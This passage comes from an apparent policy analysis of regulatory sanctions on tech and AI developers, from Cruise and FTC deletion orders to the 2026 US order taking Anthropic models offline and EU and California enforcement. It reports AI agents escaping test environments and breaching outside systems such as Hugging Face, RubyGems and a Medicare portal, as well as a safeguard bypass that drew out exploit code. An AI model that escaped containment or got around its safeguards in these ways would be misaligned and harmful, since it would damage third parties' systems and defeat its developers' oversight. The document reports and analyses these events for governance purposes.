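The three fines came to $2.1 million, about a quarter of the $8 million that Cruise paid the injured pedestrian. The suspension cost far more, though the exact amount is unknown. GM recorded $1.58 billion in restructuring charges for Cruise in 2023 and 2024 (GM (2025)). About $520 million of that fell in the last quarter of 2024, when GM decided to close the robotaxi business. The other $1.06 billion includes the cost of shelving the Origin, a vehicle designed as a robotaxi, which GM might have shelved anyway. But if the suspension caused even a tenth of that $1.06 billion, it cost about 50 times as much as the fines.

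The effects on Cruise were visible within months. Fortune (2023) reported that it cut 900 jobs, and its chief executive left. By March 2024, GM had cut about $1 billion from Cruise's annual budget, and an outside estimate of Cruise's share price had fallen from $24.27 to $11.80 in one quarter (Bensinger, *GM's Cruise valuation slashed by more than half, adding to woes*, 2024).

Very little of this was lost income. Cruise had only $102 million in revenue in 2023, and its operating loss shrank the next year because it was spending less. Cruise mainly lost time, as it had planned to launch in nearly a dozen cities. Duke University got its assurance back four days after OPRR halted its research, but Cruise had been without its driverless permits for nearly 14 months when GM gave up. Frontier developers also compete on speed, so a halt of that length would probably hurt them far more than fines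 like these.

In December 2024 GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis. It blamed the time and money needed to expand and an "increasingly competitive robotaxi market" (GM, 2024), and did not mention the suspension. By then it had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise, according to NBC New York's *GM cuts 50% of Cruise staff after ending robotaxi business*. The suspension must have contributed, since it set Cruise back while its rivals kept driving. But Ford had abandoned its self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 without a suspension, so GM might eventually have quit anyway.

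Cruise closed before anyone could learn whether the sanctions had made its reports more honest. It is also unclear how much of its punishment was for misleading regulators. All three fines were for that, but the DMV had suspended Cruise partly because its cars were unsafe, and might have done so even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first day. If so, hiding it added little more than $2.1 million in fines and a criminal charge to Cruise's punishment. A company in that position may well risk hiding an accident unless it knows that doing so would bring a much longer suspension than reporting it.

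### Orders to destroy models

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for deceiving its customers unless the company was already under an order or broke a more specific law. But it can take something valuable from the company by ordering it to delete a model. The FTC did this to Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that had harvested Facebook users' data. Rebecca Slaughter, an FTC commissioner, said in Digiday's *Why the FTC is forcing tech firms to kill their algorithms* that the order was meant to address companies' incentives for collecting data they should not have.

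The best-known case involves Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. It told users it would not apply face recognition to their photos unless they turned the feature on, but only users in a few places, including Illinois and Texas, got that choice. It also kept the photos of people who had deactivated their accounts, according to EPIC's *FTC Orders Photo App to Delete Algorithms Built on Personal Data* (2021). Everalbum used its customers' photos to develop face recognition, which it sold to other businesses.

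The FTC's 2021 settlement with Everalbum required the company to delete the photos and face data it had wrongly kept or used. The company also had 90 days to destroy any models or algorithms developed "in whole or in part" with them. The settlement included no fine, but it imposed reporting duties for 20 years, according to the law firm Weil.

Mintz (2024), another law firm, lists three later settlements with similar terms:

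- **WW and Kurbo, 2022.** WW, formerly Weight Watchers, had collected children's data through its weight-loss app Kurbo without their parents' consent. It paid $1.5 million and had to destroy models built from the data.
- **Edmodo, 2023.** The FTC made this education company destroy models built from children's data for which it lacked valid consent.
- **Rite Aid, 2023.** The pharmacy chain's face-recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid had to delete the images and anything built from them, tell outside companies that held them to do the same, and stop using face recognition for surveillance for five years.

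The companies themselves report whether they have complied. Everalbum, by then called Paravision, told the FTC in January 2022 that it had deleted its models. This shows only that the company said so, though Mintz treats it as proof that FTC orders lead to the destruction of algorithms. The World Privacy Forum, an advocacy group, supported the order but wanted compliance reports to be public. Companies have a real incentive to tell the truth, because a false report would expose them to fines for breaking the order. No company is publicly known to have kept a model it was ordered to destroy, but outsiders would find it very hard to notice if one had.

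The FTC now seems less willing to order deletion. In March 2026 commissioner Mark Meador said that people saw deletion as one of "the more extreme measures", as Hughes and Whitford reported in *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (2026). On the same day, the FTC announced a settlement with the dating site OkCupid that required no deletion. In 2014, contrary to its privacy policy, OkCupid had given nearly three million users' photos to Clarifai, a face-recognition company in which OkCupid's founders had invested. The FTC also alleged that OkCupid and its parent company tried to obstruct the investigation. The settlement imposed no fine and mainly forbade the companies from misrepresenting how they handle data.

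Clarifai, which the FTC had not accused of anything, certified a week later that it had deleted the photos. It then told a member of Congress that it had also deleted the models trained on them, according to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos* (2026). Publicity and a congressional inquiry seem to have had roughly the same effect as a deletion order. But Clarifai deleted the photos 12 years after getting them, and it did not say how long it had used the models.

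### Whether deletion would work on a frontier model

If a developer has published a model for anyone to download, ordering the developer to delete it does not remove the copies other people already have. *On the modification and revocation of open source licences* (2024) points out that nobody knows how the FTC would treat a company ordered to destroy a model it had already released openly. Deletion is more practical when a model is stored only on the servers of the developer or its cloud provider. Even then, nobody can prove that no copy remains, so a regulator would want storage records and sworn statements from the staff who had access.

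The developer may also have used the model to build others, by training them on its answers or having it grade their work. The Everalbum order's phrase "in whole or in part" might cover these later models, but someone would have to find them. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* (2026), on the same problem in copyright law, proposes that courts presume a suspect model is tainted unless its developer shows otherwise. That seems sensible for the developer's own later models, since it has the training records. It would be harsh on a competitor that had trained on the model's public answers without knowing of any breach.

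Engineers also learn from a training run which methods work or fail, and they will remember this after they delete the model. *Copyright Laundering Through the AI Ouroboros* borrows a remedy for this from trade-secret law, a "head-start" injunction, which bars the use of a model for as long as it would have taken to develop lawfully. If a developer had skipped a review and started training three months early, the regulator would make it wait three months before releasing the model. A regulator can enforce a delay more easily than it can make engineers forget, but a delay equal to the head start only cancels the gain. If the regulator catches half of such breaches, the delay would have to be about six months to make skipping the review unprofitable on average.

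Most of the technical literature on deletion is instead about how to remove the effect of one unlawful input without destroying the whole model. Training spreads the influence of each example through the model, so a developer must either find and reverse that influence or train again from scratch. *Report of the 1st Workshop on Generative AI and Law* (2023) judged that methods for finding it were mostly not yet practical for deployed systems. *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023) describes one way developers can prepare, which is to train several smaller models on separate parts of the data and average their answers. Removing some of the data then means dropping only one of those models. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) accepts that targeted removal could in principle take fewer resources than deleting or retraining a whole model, but warns against expecting too much from it.

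Without a reliable way to remove one input from a model, a regulator must either tolerate the breach or order the whole model deleted. Read literally, the Everalbum wording would require deleting a frontier model over a few unlawful photos among billions of lawful files. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) calls deletion "an exceptionally harsh remedy" because it throws away all the computing that went into the model. A court would probably refuse to order it for so small a violation.

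Tracing which data caused the problem matters much less if the developer trained without a required review, or continued after a test result that should have stopped it. Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so a regulator could order them to delete only the copies made after the breach and let them resume from the last lawful one. That order would be much more proportionate than what most critics of deletion have in mind, though it depends on accurate training logs.

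A regulator can also take a model offline without destroying it, as a US order did with two Anthropic models in June 2026. This preserves the evidence and allows the decision to be reversed on appeal. But the developer could still study the model or use it internally, and someone could steal it. It may be best to lock the model away during the investigation and destroy it only once the case is final.

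### Whether deletion takes away the profit

The argument for deletion is that a company should not keep what it gained by breaking the rules. Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that the settlement made Everalbum "forfeit the fruits of its deception". *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright infringement in AI training, argues that if a company can keep the model and pay a manageable penalty, breaking the law can be cheaper than buying a licence. Unlike a capped fine, the loss from deletion rises with the model's value.

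Suppose an unauthorized model costs $1 billion to train and would bring in $1.5 billion. If the fine is capped at $10 million, the developer makes $490 million even if it is certain to be caught. If the regulator instead deleted the model before the developer sold any access, a developer that was caught would lose the full $1 billion, and the breach would lose money on average if the chance of being caught exceeded one in three. If the deletion came after the developer had collected half the revenue, that threshold would rise to two in three.

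The main weakness of deletion as the FTC has practised it is its slowness. Developers replace frontier models within months, so an order issued several years after the breach would destroy a model the company no longer sold. A regulator would then also need to impose a fine based on what the model had earned.

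## The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026

The FTC ordered companies to destroy models long after they had started using them. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department acted within three days of a release, using export-control law to force two new Anthropic models off the market. It did not accuse Anthropic of exceeding an authorization, because Anthropic had not needed one.

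### From release to shutdown

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, after weeks of infighting over how strict it should be, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The order gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary review of new models. The director of the National Security Agency would use a classified test of models' hacking ability to decide which were powerful enough to qualify.

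On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 was available to the public and had safeguards that include classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests resembling cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of organizations that use it to defend computer systems.

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June. From then on the company needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone.

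On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for selected American organizations. Bove (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that there were more than 100 of them, including federal agencies. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back the next day after 19 days offline.

### What Anthropic had permission to do

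No law required Anthropic to get a licence before releasing the models, and the voluntary review did not yet exist. Anthropic had still done much of what the review would ask for. It gave the government a preview and worked with it to reduce the risks, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved its release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, Miami Herald, 2026). If so, the approval had no legal force and did not protect Anthropic from the order three days later.

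Lutnick's letter therefore imposed a new requirement on a product already on sale. Anthropic would have broken the law only if it had kept serving foreign users afterwards. The case does not show whether a sanction prevents a repeat violation, but it is the best evidence so far of how frontier developers react when a government suddenly stops one of them.

The executive order's disclaimer of mandatory preclearance did not rule out the directive. The disclaimer covers only the order's own section on frontier models, and the Federal Register text leaves intact any authority that agencies already have by law. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* called the directive "the mandatory preclearance regime that order disclaimed", which fairly describes the directive's effect but not the disclaimer's scope. Developers who read the disclaimer as a promise that nobody would block a release read too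 much into it.

### Two accounts of the cause

Both sides agree that the dispute began with a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit them. The two sides disagree about how dangerous this was and how Anthropic responded.

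In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), officials said that Amazon and five other companies had unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model, and that Anthropic dismissed the government's concerns. The officials had told Anthropic beforehand that this release would be the first test of the executive order. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that the administration had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) quotes him as saying that the company "prioritized the continued offering of the consumer model over safety".

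Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow problem. The letter gave no details. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that officials had first called and asked the company to pull Fable 5 within 90 minutes, without explaining why, and that the company never refused to fix anything.

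These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Anthropic may have been willing to fix a flaw but unwilling to withdraw the model before seeing proof of one. Bove cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily. An official who believed the model was a working cyberweapon would reasonably see his resistance as reckless.

The technical evidence made public so far favors Anthropic, though most of it comes from Anthropic. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company reported that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could write the same exploit code. These results make the government's stated reason look weaker, because Lutnick had cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the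 Anthropic models. But officials may have feared that one bypass would lead to others, and on that Friday they did not have Anthropic's test results.

The government has not published its own assessment. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee in July that the order rested on an "evaluation of the risks" and not on a phone call, according to S&P Global (2026). When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's team for testing AI models. Anthropic says CAISI later tested both the original and the improved safeguards and found them "extraordinarily strong". If both statements are accurate, the government's testers thought well of the safeguards that the order treated as inadequate.

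Anthropic's history with the administration adds to the doubt. In February the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* noted that nobody had explained why Commerce singled out Anthropic's models. Other companies could conclude, as with EcoHealth's debarment, that the target's politics mattered more than its conduct.

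### An export without anything leaving the building

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which lets Commerce tell a company privately that it needs a licence for particular exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, with no public rulemaking. Commerce had sent these letters fairly regularly to stop chip sales to China, but it had never used one to control access to an AI model.

The letter cited two powers. The first, from a 2018 statute, allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The second lets Commerce require a licence for exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Under a related rule, giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States counts as exporting it to that person's home country.

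Export-control lawyers doubted that these powers covered the case. Fable 5 stays on a server while users send it prompts and receive answers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) pointed out that Commerce had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In January the House had passed a bill to bring remote access under export law, which suggests that existing law did not cover it. The letter also covered every foreign national, although the rule on military intelligence applies only to specific countries.

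The government's best reply is that users can extract a model's abilities without obtaining the model itself. In distillation, a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains a rival on the answers, and Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argued by analogy that engineers can often reconstruct a program's source code from the finished software, yet the export rules do not treat giving a foreigner the finished software as releasing the source code. Rozenshtein thought the government's authority at least plausible on its face and suggested another argument for it, that some of the model's answers might themselves count as controlled technology.

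These doubts made little practical difference. Lutnick had threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties", so Anthropic could have kept the models online only by risking prosecution. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little left to block. A suspension this short may always end before a judge can rule on it.

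Checks inside the government therefore matter more, but in this case they were limited. Kessler said that an "is informed" letter does not need formal agreement from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications.

The order was also poorly targeted. Officials were worried about Fable 5's safeguards, but they also cut off the organizations using Mythos 5 to find and fix vulnerabilities. They barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from the models too, and Rozenshtein noted that some of them might have been needed to fix the problem. An order to block the reported technique by a set date would have dealt with the specific complaint and left both models running. But if officials were right that the bypass exposed everything the model could do, leaving it online for even a few more days might have been too risky.

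### What it took to lift the order

The letter applied "until further notice" and invited Anthropic to apply for licences, according to a Bloomberg report that News Times reprinted as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Commerce did not publish conditions for lifting the order, whereas OHRP had given Johns Hopkins written terms for restarting research.

Anthropic's staff met officials almost every day and trained a new classifier that, by the company's count, blocks the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases. The classifier also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming, and if Anthropic's tests are right, weaker models could do what it is meant to prevent anyway.

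Anthropic also made several promises to the government:

- It would give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, with its own engineers on hand during testing.
- It would tell them quickly about serious bypasses and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide computing power and dedicated staff for joint security research.
- It would help to write a voluntary standard for the whole industry.

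It is unclear whether the classifier or Anthropic's promises ended the suspension. According to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Lutnick's letter of 26 June cited "significant progress" and Anthropic's commitment to work on protocols for security assessments, which suggests the promises influenced the decision. Mythos 5 also returned before Fable 5 despite having fewer safeguards, so officials seem to have cared at least as much about who was using a model as about how well it was protected.

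### OpenAI holds back GPT-5.6

OpenAI was the next developer to limit access to a model, this time before launch. It had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June, but two White House offices asked it to start with a small group of government-approved partners. OpenAI agreed, but wrote in *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* that such a process should not become "the long-term default". According to Axios, this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch.

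After CAISI ran more tests, a source told Axios that OpenAI had a green light. Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the public launch would follow on 9 July, 13 days after the limited launch. A White House official objected to the term "green light", saying "No such permission is required or granted" and that companies alone decide when to release their models.

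About a week later, Kessler described the position differently, telling the House committee that companies now knew Commerce had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. A developer who heard both statements would probably pay more attention to Kessler's.

The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) attributes OpenAI's restraint to what happened to Anthropic. The timing fits, and the threat must have made it harder to refuse. But OpenAI was already discussing the release with officials before the Anthropic order, and a source told Axios that the government intervened because GPT-5.6 was about as capable as Mythos. OpenAI might have agreed to a short delay anyway.

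The request also weakens the theory that the administration only wanted to punish Anthropic, since the administration soon restricted a model of similar ability from its rival OpenAI. The companies were still treated unequally, because OpenAI got a request before its launch and could warn its customers, while Anthropic got an order after people had started to rely on its product.

### A rulebook that companies must remember

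The White House finished the framework for voluntary reviews by its deadline at the start of August and decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Officials then presented the final text to selected companies at a meeting but did not let them copy or photograph it. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026) reported that the companies were working largely from memory a month later.

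The known details come from people who attended. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reported that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either. During the review, officials would keep the model in a secure environment and log everyone who used it. They encouraged companies to submit nearly finished models instead of early versions, which makes the test more realistic but leaves the developer less time to fix whatever the testers find.

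The framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download. This gap is odd because advance review is most useful for a model that no later order can take offline. It also gives a developer that dislikes the review a reason to publish its model openly, although few companies would give up the revenue.

How the government has used the framework since is unclear. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organizations, after slowing the launch to test the model for dangerous hacking abilities, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). OpenAI's own safety framework called for caution at that level of ability, so the company might have staged the release even without the government's review. That month, companies were still asking how to contact the government about a new model and who would examine it.

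The text was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, and no public version seems to have appeared since. Smaller developers are in the worst position. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported that companies left out of the briefings might not volunteer for a review they know little about.

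### What developers learn from a suspension without a rule

The June order shows that a regulator can take a frontier developer's models offline within hours. The FDA typically needed years to bar an investigator, and OPRR wrote to Duke for months before halting its research. Anthropic produced a new safeguard and a list of commitments in 18 days, so acting quickly gives a regulator a lot of leverage.

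But a threat encourages precautions only if taking them makes the penalty less likely. Suppose a suspension would cost a developer $200 million. If extra safety testing lowers the chance of suspension from 10 percent to 2 percent, it saves the developer $16 million on average. If testing lowers the chance only to 9 percent, because officials might well suspend the model anyway, it saves $2 million. A more expensive suspension would raise both figures, but the developer still wouldn't know which precautions make a suspension less likely.

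Anthropic had reason to think its precautions counted for little. Before launch, it had let the government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers attack Fable 5's safeguards for thousands of hours. It also argued that no developer can yet stop every bypass, and that a rule against narrow ones would therefore halt nearly all new releases. Commerce did not explain how developers could tell which bypasses it would tolerate and which would lead it to order a model offline.

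The episode showed the value of good relations with officials. People in the administration told Fox Business that Anthropic could have avoided the controls by engaging more deeply. OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington while the government tested GPT-5.6. Some of this contact is useful, because testers learn more when the developer's engineers are present. However, relying on these relations favors large companies with people in Washington and rewards a developer for being agreeable whether or not its model is safe. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, called the result an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", according to PYMNTS.

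An unexplained suspension could also discourage people from reporting flaws. Amazon's report led to the worldwide shutdown of a product in which Amazon had a financial interest, and another partner might hesitate to report a similar flaw. There is no sign of this at Anthropic, which opened a new channel for outsiders to report bypasses of Fable 5. But Anthropic did so while the government was watching closely, and a developer that has not yet attracted the government's attention may prefer not to look for flaws in its models.

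Anthropic is drafting part of the missing standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. They propose rating a bypass by how much it adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to use, and how easy it is to find. By Anthropic's own tests, the June bypass would score low on the first measure. A company has an interest in a scale that would have cleared it, so the government should set the threshold for a suspension itself, even if it borrows the measures.

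The administration has a reasonable case for keeping some of this secret. A published test of hacking ability would help developers train models to pass it, and a list of known weaknesses would help attackers. A detailed rule written in June might also have been out of date by autumn. Kessler told Congress that more regulation does not necessarily mean more security.

But the procedure can be public even if the test is classified. The government could state in advance who decides on a suspension, what evidence the developer may see, how soon someone outside the department must review the decision, and what the developer must do to end the suspension. Only days before the letter arrived, Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous models, with protection against favoritism and arbitrary decisions. The Center for American Progress, which distrusts this administration, also thinks Congress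 may need to authorize temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review. Under such rules, Commerce could still have acted on 12 June, but Anthropic would have known that evening what it had to fix.

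## After-the-fact enforcement under the EU AI Act and California's frontier AI law

The Commerce Department took Anthropic's models offline under a requirement that did not exist when Anthropic released them. By contrast, the European Union and California published their duties and penalties in advance. The European Commission can question a developer, test its model, order the model off the market and fine the developer. California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework. Neither had publicly fined a frontier developer under these laws by early December 2026, but both had started to act in response to AI agents that escaped from test environments that summer.

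### The Commission's powers

The EU AI Act covers companies that put general-purpose AI models on the EU market, wherever the companies are based. These companies do not need a licence, but they must meet conditions, which are strictest for models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations falls into this category. Developers of such models must evaluate and secure the models, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents.

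These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of AI, sets out its powers in a guide to the Act. The Commission would normally use them in this order:

1. **Request information (Article 91).** The Commission can ask for the documents a developer must keep and for anything else it needs.
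2. **Evaluate the model (Article 92).** If the documents are insufficient, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, it can demand access to the model and test it, or have independent experts do so.
3. **Require measures (Article 93).** It can tell the developer to meet its duties, or to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern".
4. **Restrict, withdraw or recall the model (also Article 93).** The developer must then limit sales in the EU or end them.
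5. **Impose a fine (Article 101).** The maximum is 3 percent of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can fine a developer that deliberately or negligently broke a duty, even if it has not ordered the developer to do anything first. Before imposing the fine, it must show the company its preliminary findings and hear the reply. It can also fine a developer for giving misleading information or refusing access to a model. A developer may instead offer commitments to reduce a systemic risk, and the Commission can make these binding and close the matter. This is similar to OHRP's corrective action plan, and it will probably be a popular way to end cases because it spares both sides a court fight.

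In *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026), Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin points out that a company ordered to withdraw a model can say it has shut that model down and is using a different one. Pandit wants regulators to spell out what else they could require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the developer has fixed the problem. If a model escaped from a test, cutting off its access would work much better than ordering its withdrawal, because the model may never have been on sale.

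Companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces these rules. A panel of 60 independent experts can also send the office a formal alert, and the office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The US Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), by comparison, opened evaluations at its own discretion.

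The AI Office is small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Office's enforcement powers began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). But that is several times as many as OHRP's compliance division had, and the unit has far fewer organizations to watch.

### The first test case

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations during tests, and in September Google reported something similar about a Gemini model.

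The Commission had sent its first formal requests for information by 21 September, according to Soares. The requests covered how developers secure their models, whether they let outsiders test them and how they monitor the models after release. On 14 October Henna Virkkunen, who leads technology policy at the Commission, announced in Dublin that the AI Office had "started enforcing these rules".

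According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), Virkkunen did not name any companies there. But Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests about the escapes because the AI Office thought the documents they had volunteered were insufficient.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or be delayed until January. Asked about this, a spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). About five months after the attack on Hugging Face, the Commission was still at the first of its five steps.

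That is faster than the FDA's case against James Wilson, but an order about the models OpenAI was testing in July could still come after the company has stopped using them.

### Whether the Act covers an escape from a test

Article 2 of the EU AI Act exempts research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, telling Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". He thought it "a bit of a stretch" to treat an agent's escape as its developer putting it into service.

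Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees a similar difficulty. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a company places something on the market, and that there is no clear consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply before then.

A Commission official told Euronews anonymously that the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act "becomes enforceable" if a model escapes and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example, and Euronews noted that the incident had affected customers in the EU. The Commission has also said that developers must assess and reduce risks, including loss of control, "across the entire lifecycle of the model", starting with its main training run. On this view, an escape could show that the developer had assessed those risks badly.

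Scannell has the better reading of the exemption itself. The exemption depends on whether the developer has put the model on the market, and an attack that affects European customers does not amount to that. The Act withholds the exemption from testing in "real world conditions", but it defines such testing as trying out a system for its intended purpose to gather data, and an accident does not easily fit that definition.

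The lifecycle argument is more convincing if the developer later sells the same model in the EU, because the model's lifecycle would then include the tests before its release. A developer that ignored an actual loss of control could hardly have properly assessed the risk of one. If the model is experimental and never goes on sale, it is much harder to say which duty the developer broke.

OpenAI reported the Hugging Face attack to the AI Office, which makes the exemption a little harder to rely on, although it may have reported the attack only to be safe. OpenAI could also contest a fine because the attack took place in July, before the Commission's powers, including the power to fine, began on 2 August. The Commission can probably still investigate, since the duties already applied in July.

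Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, thinks the Commission already has the legal powers it needs and that the AI Office mainly lacks political backing, staff and expertise. That may be true for models on sale, but if courts accept Scannell's reading, a developer could keep its riskiest experiments outside the Act by not selling the models involved. The EU could close this gap by allowing developers to sell frontier models there only if they safely contain all their tests. Most frontier developers want European customers, so they would have a strong reason to comply.

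### Incidents that came to light late

The Commission can act only on incidents it knows about. In May 2026 OpenAI's agents got into RubyGems, a public library of software. RubyGems stopped new registrations for four days and removed more than 500 malicious files, according to The Brussels Times' *OpenAI confirms autonomous AI breaches* (2026). OpenAI confirmed its agents' involvement only in September, after independent security researchers published an account. It said the agents had been trying to reach the internet for "harmless tasks". It could not confirm the researchers' claim that the agents had looked for security flaws to exploit, it said.

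A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had not filed a formal report on this incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. OpenAI also did not report a case in which its agents turned a German-language website into an improvised discussion forum.

OpenAI may not have broken the law by staying silent. The Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be. Euractiv suggested that OpenAI may be reading the duty narrowly. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that the Hugging Face attack had to be reported but that future incidents might not qualify.

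In a similar case in Australia, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. The government did not hear about it until September, Information Age reported that November in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". As with EcoHealth's late report, the authorities lost months in which they could have asked questions and demanded changes.

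These delays mattered because OpenAI's agents breached other systems in the meantime. If OpenAI had reported the RubyGems incident promptly, regulators would have had about two months' warning before the attack on Hugging Face. The Commission could not yet have ordered OpenAI to do anything, but it could have asked how the company was containing its tests. Other companies could have watched for OpenAI's agents.

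However, OpenAI may not have known what its agents were doing. It has said it learned that it had lost control of the agents at Hugging Face only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. The EU's code of practice is a voluntary guide to meeting the Act's duties, which OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed. It gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after they become aware that their model was involved. This deadline is flawed because a developer that monitors its agents poorly gets more time to report, and one that doesn't monitor them may never have to.

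A regulator could require developers to review their test logs on a fixed schedule and treat a failure to do so as a violation in itself. Fischer and Presta (2026) write in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decide how, when and what to report after such incidents.

### How California enforces a company's own framework

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risks of their models, and to follow it. A developer can be fined up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it departs from its framework, makes misleading statements about compliance, or fails to report certain incidents.

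Only the state's attorney general can sue for these fines, not customers, competitors or victims of an escaped agent. Employees can sue if a company retaliates against them for reporting dangers. Victims may be able to sue under other laws. According to Bot Mutiny, a legal nonprofit has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack under California's computer crime law, and OpenAI calls the suit completely without merit.

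SB 53 lets each developer, rather than the state, decide which tests it should run. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are". The rules can therefore change as quickly as the technology, and a company cannot easily complain that rules it chose are unreasonable.

SB 53 lets a developer change the promises in its own framework. If the change is important, the developer only has to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. A company fined for breaking a promise could therefore avoid a second violation by promising less. The attorney general could prevent this by requiring the company, in any settlement, to keep its original promise.

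### Two allegations against OpenAI

The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 in February 2026. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its main safety policy, called for special safeguards on models with high cybersecurity risk, to prevent the models from doing things like deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. OpenAI had put GPT-5.3-Codex in that category, but the Midas Project said the company appeared to have released it without the safeguards (Fortune, 2026).

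OpenAI denied this, saying the safeguards were needed only when high cybersecurity risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work for long periods without human help. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify its intent in the safety report that accompanied the model.

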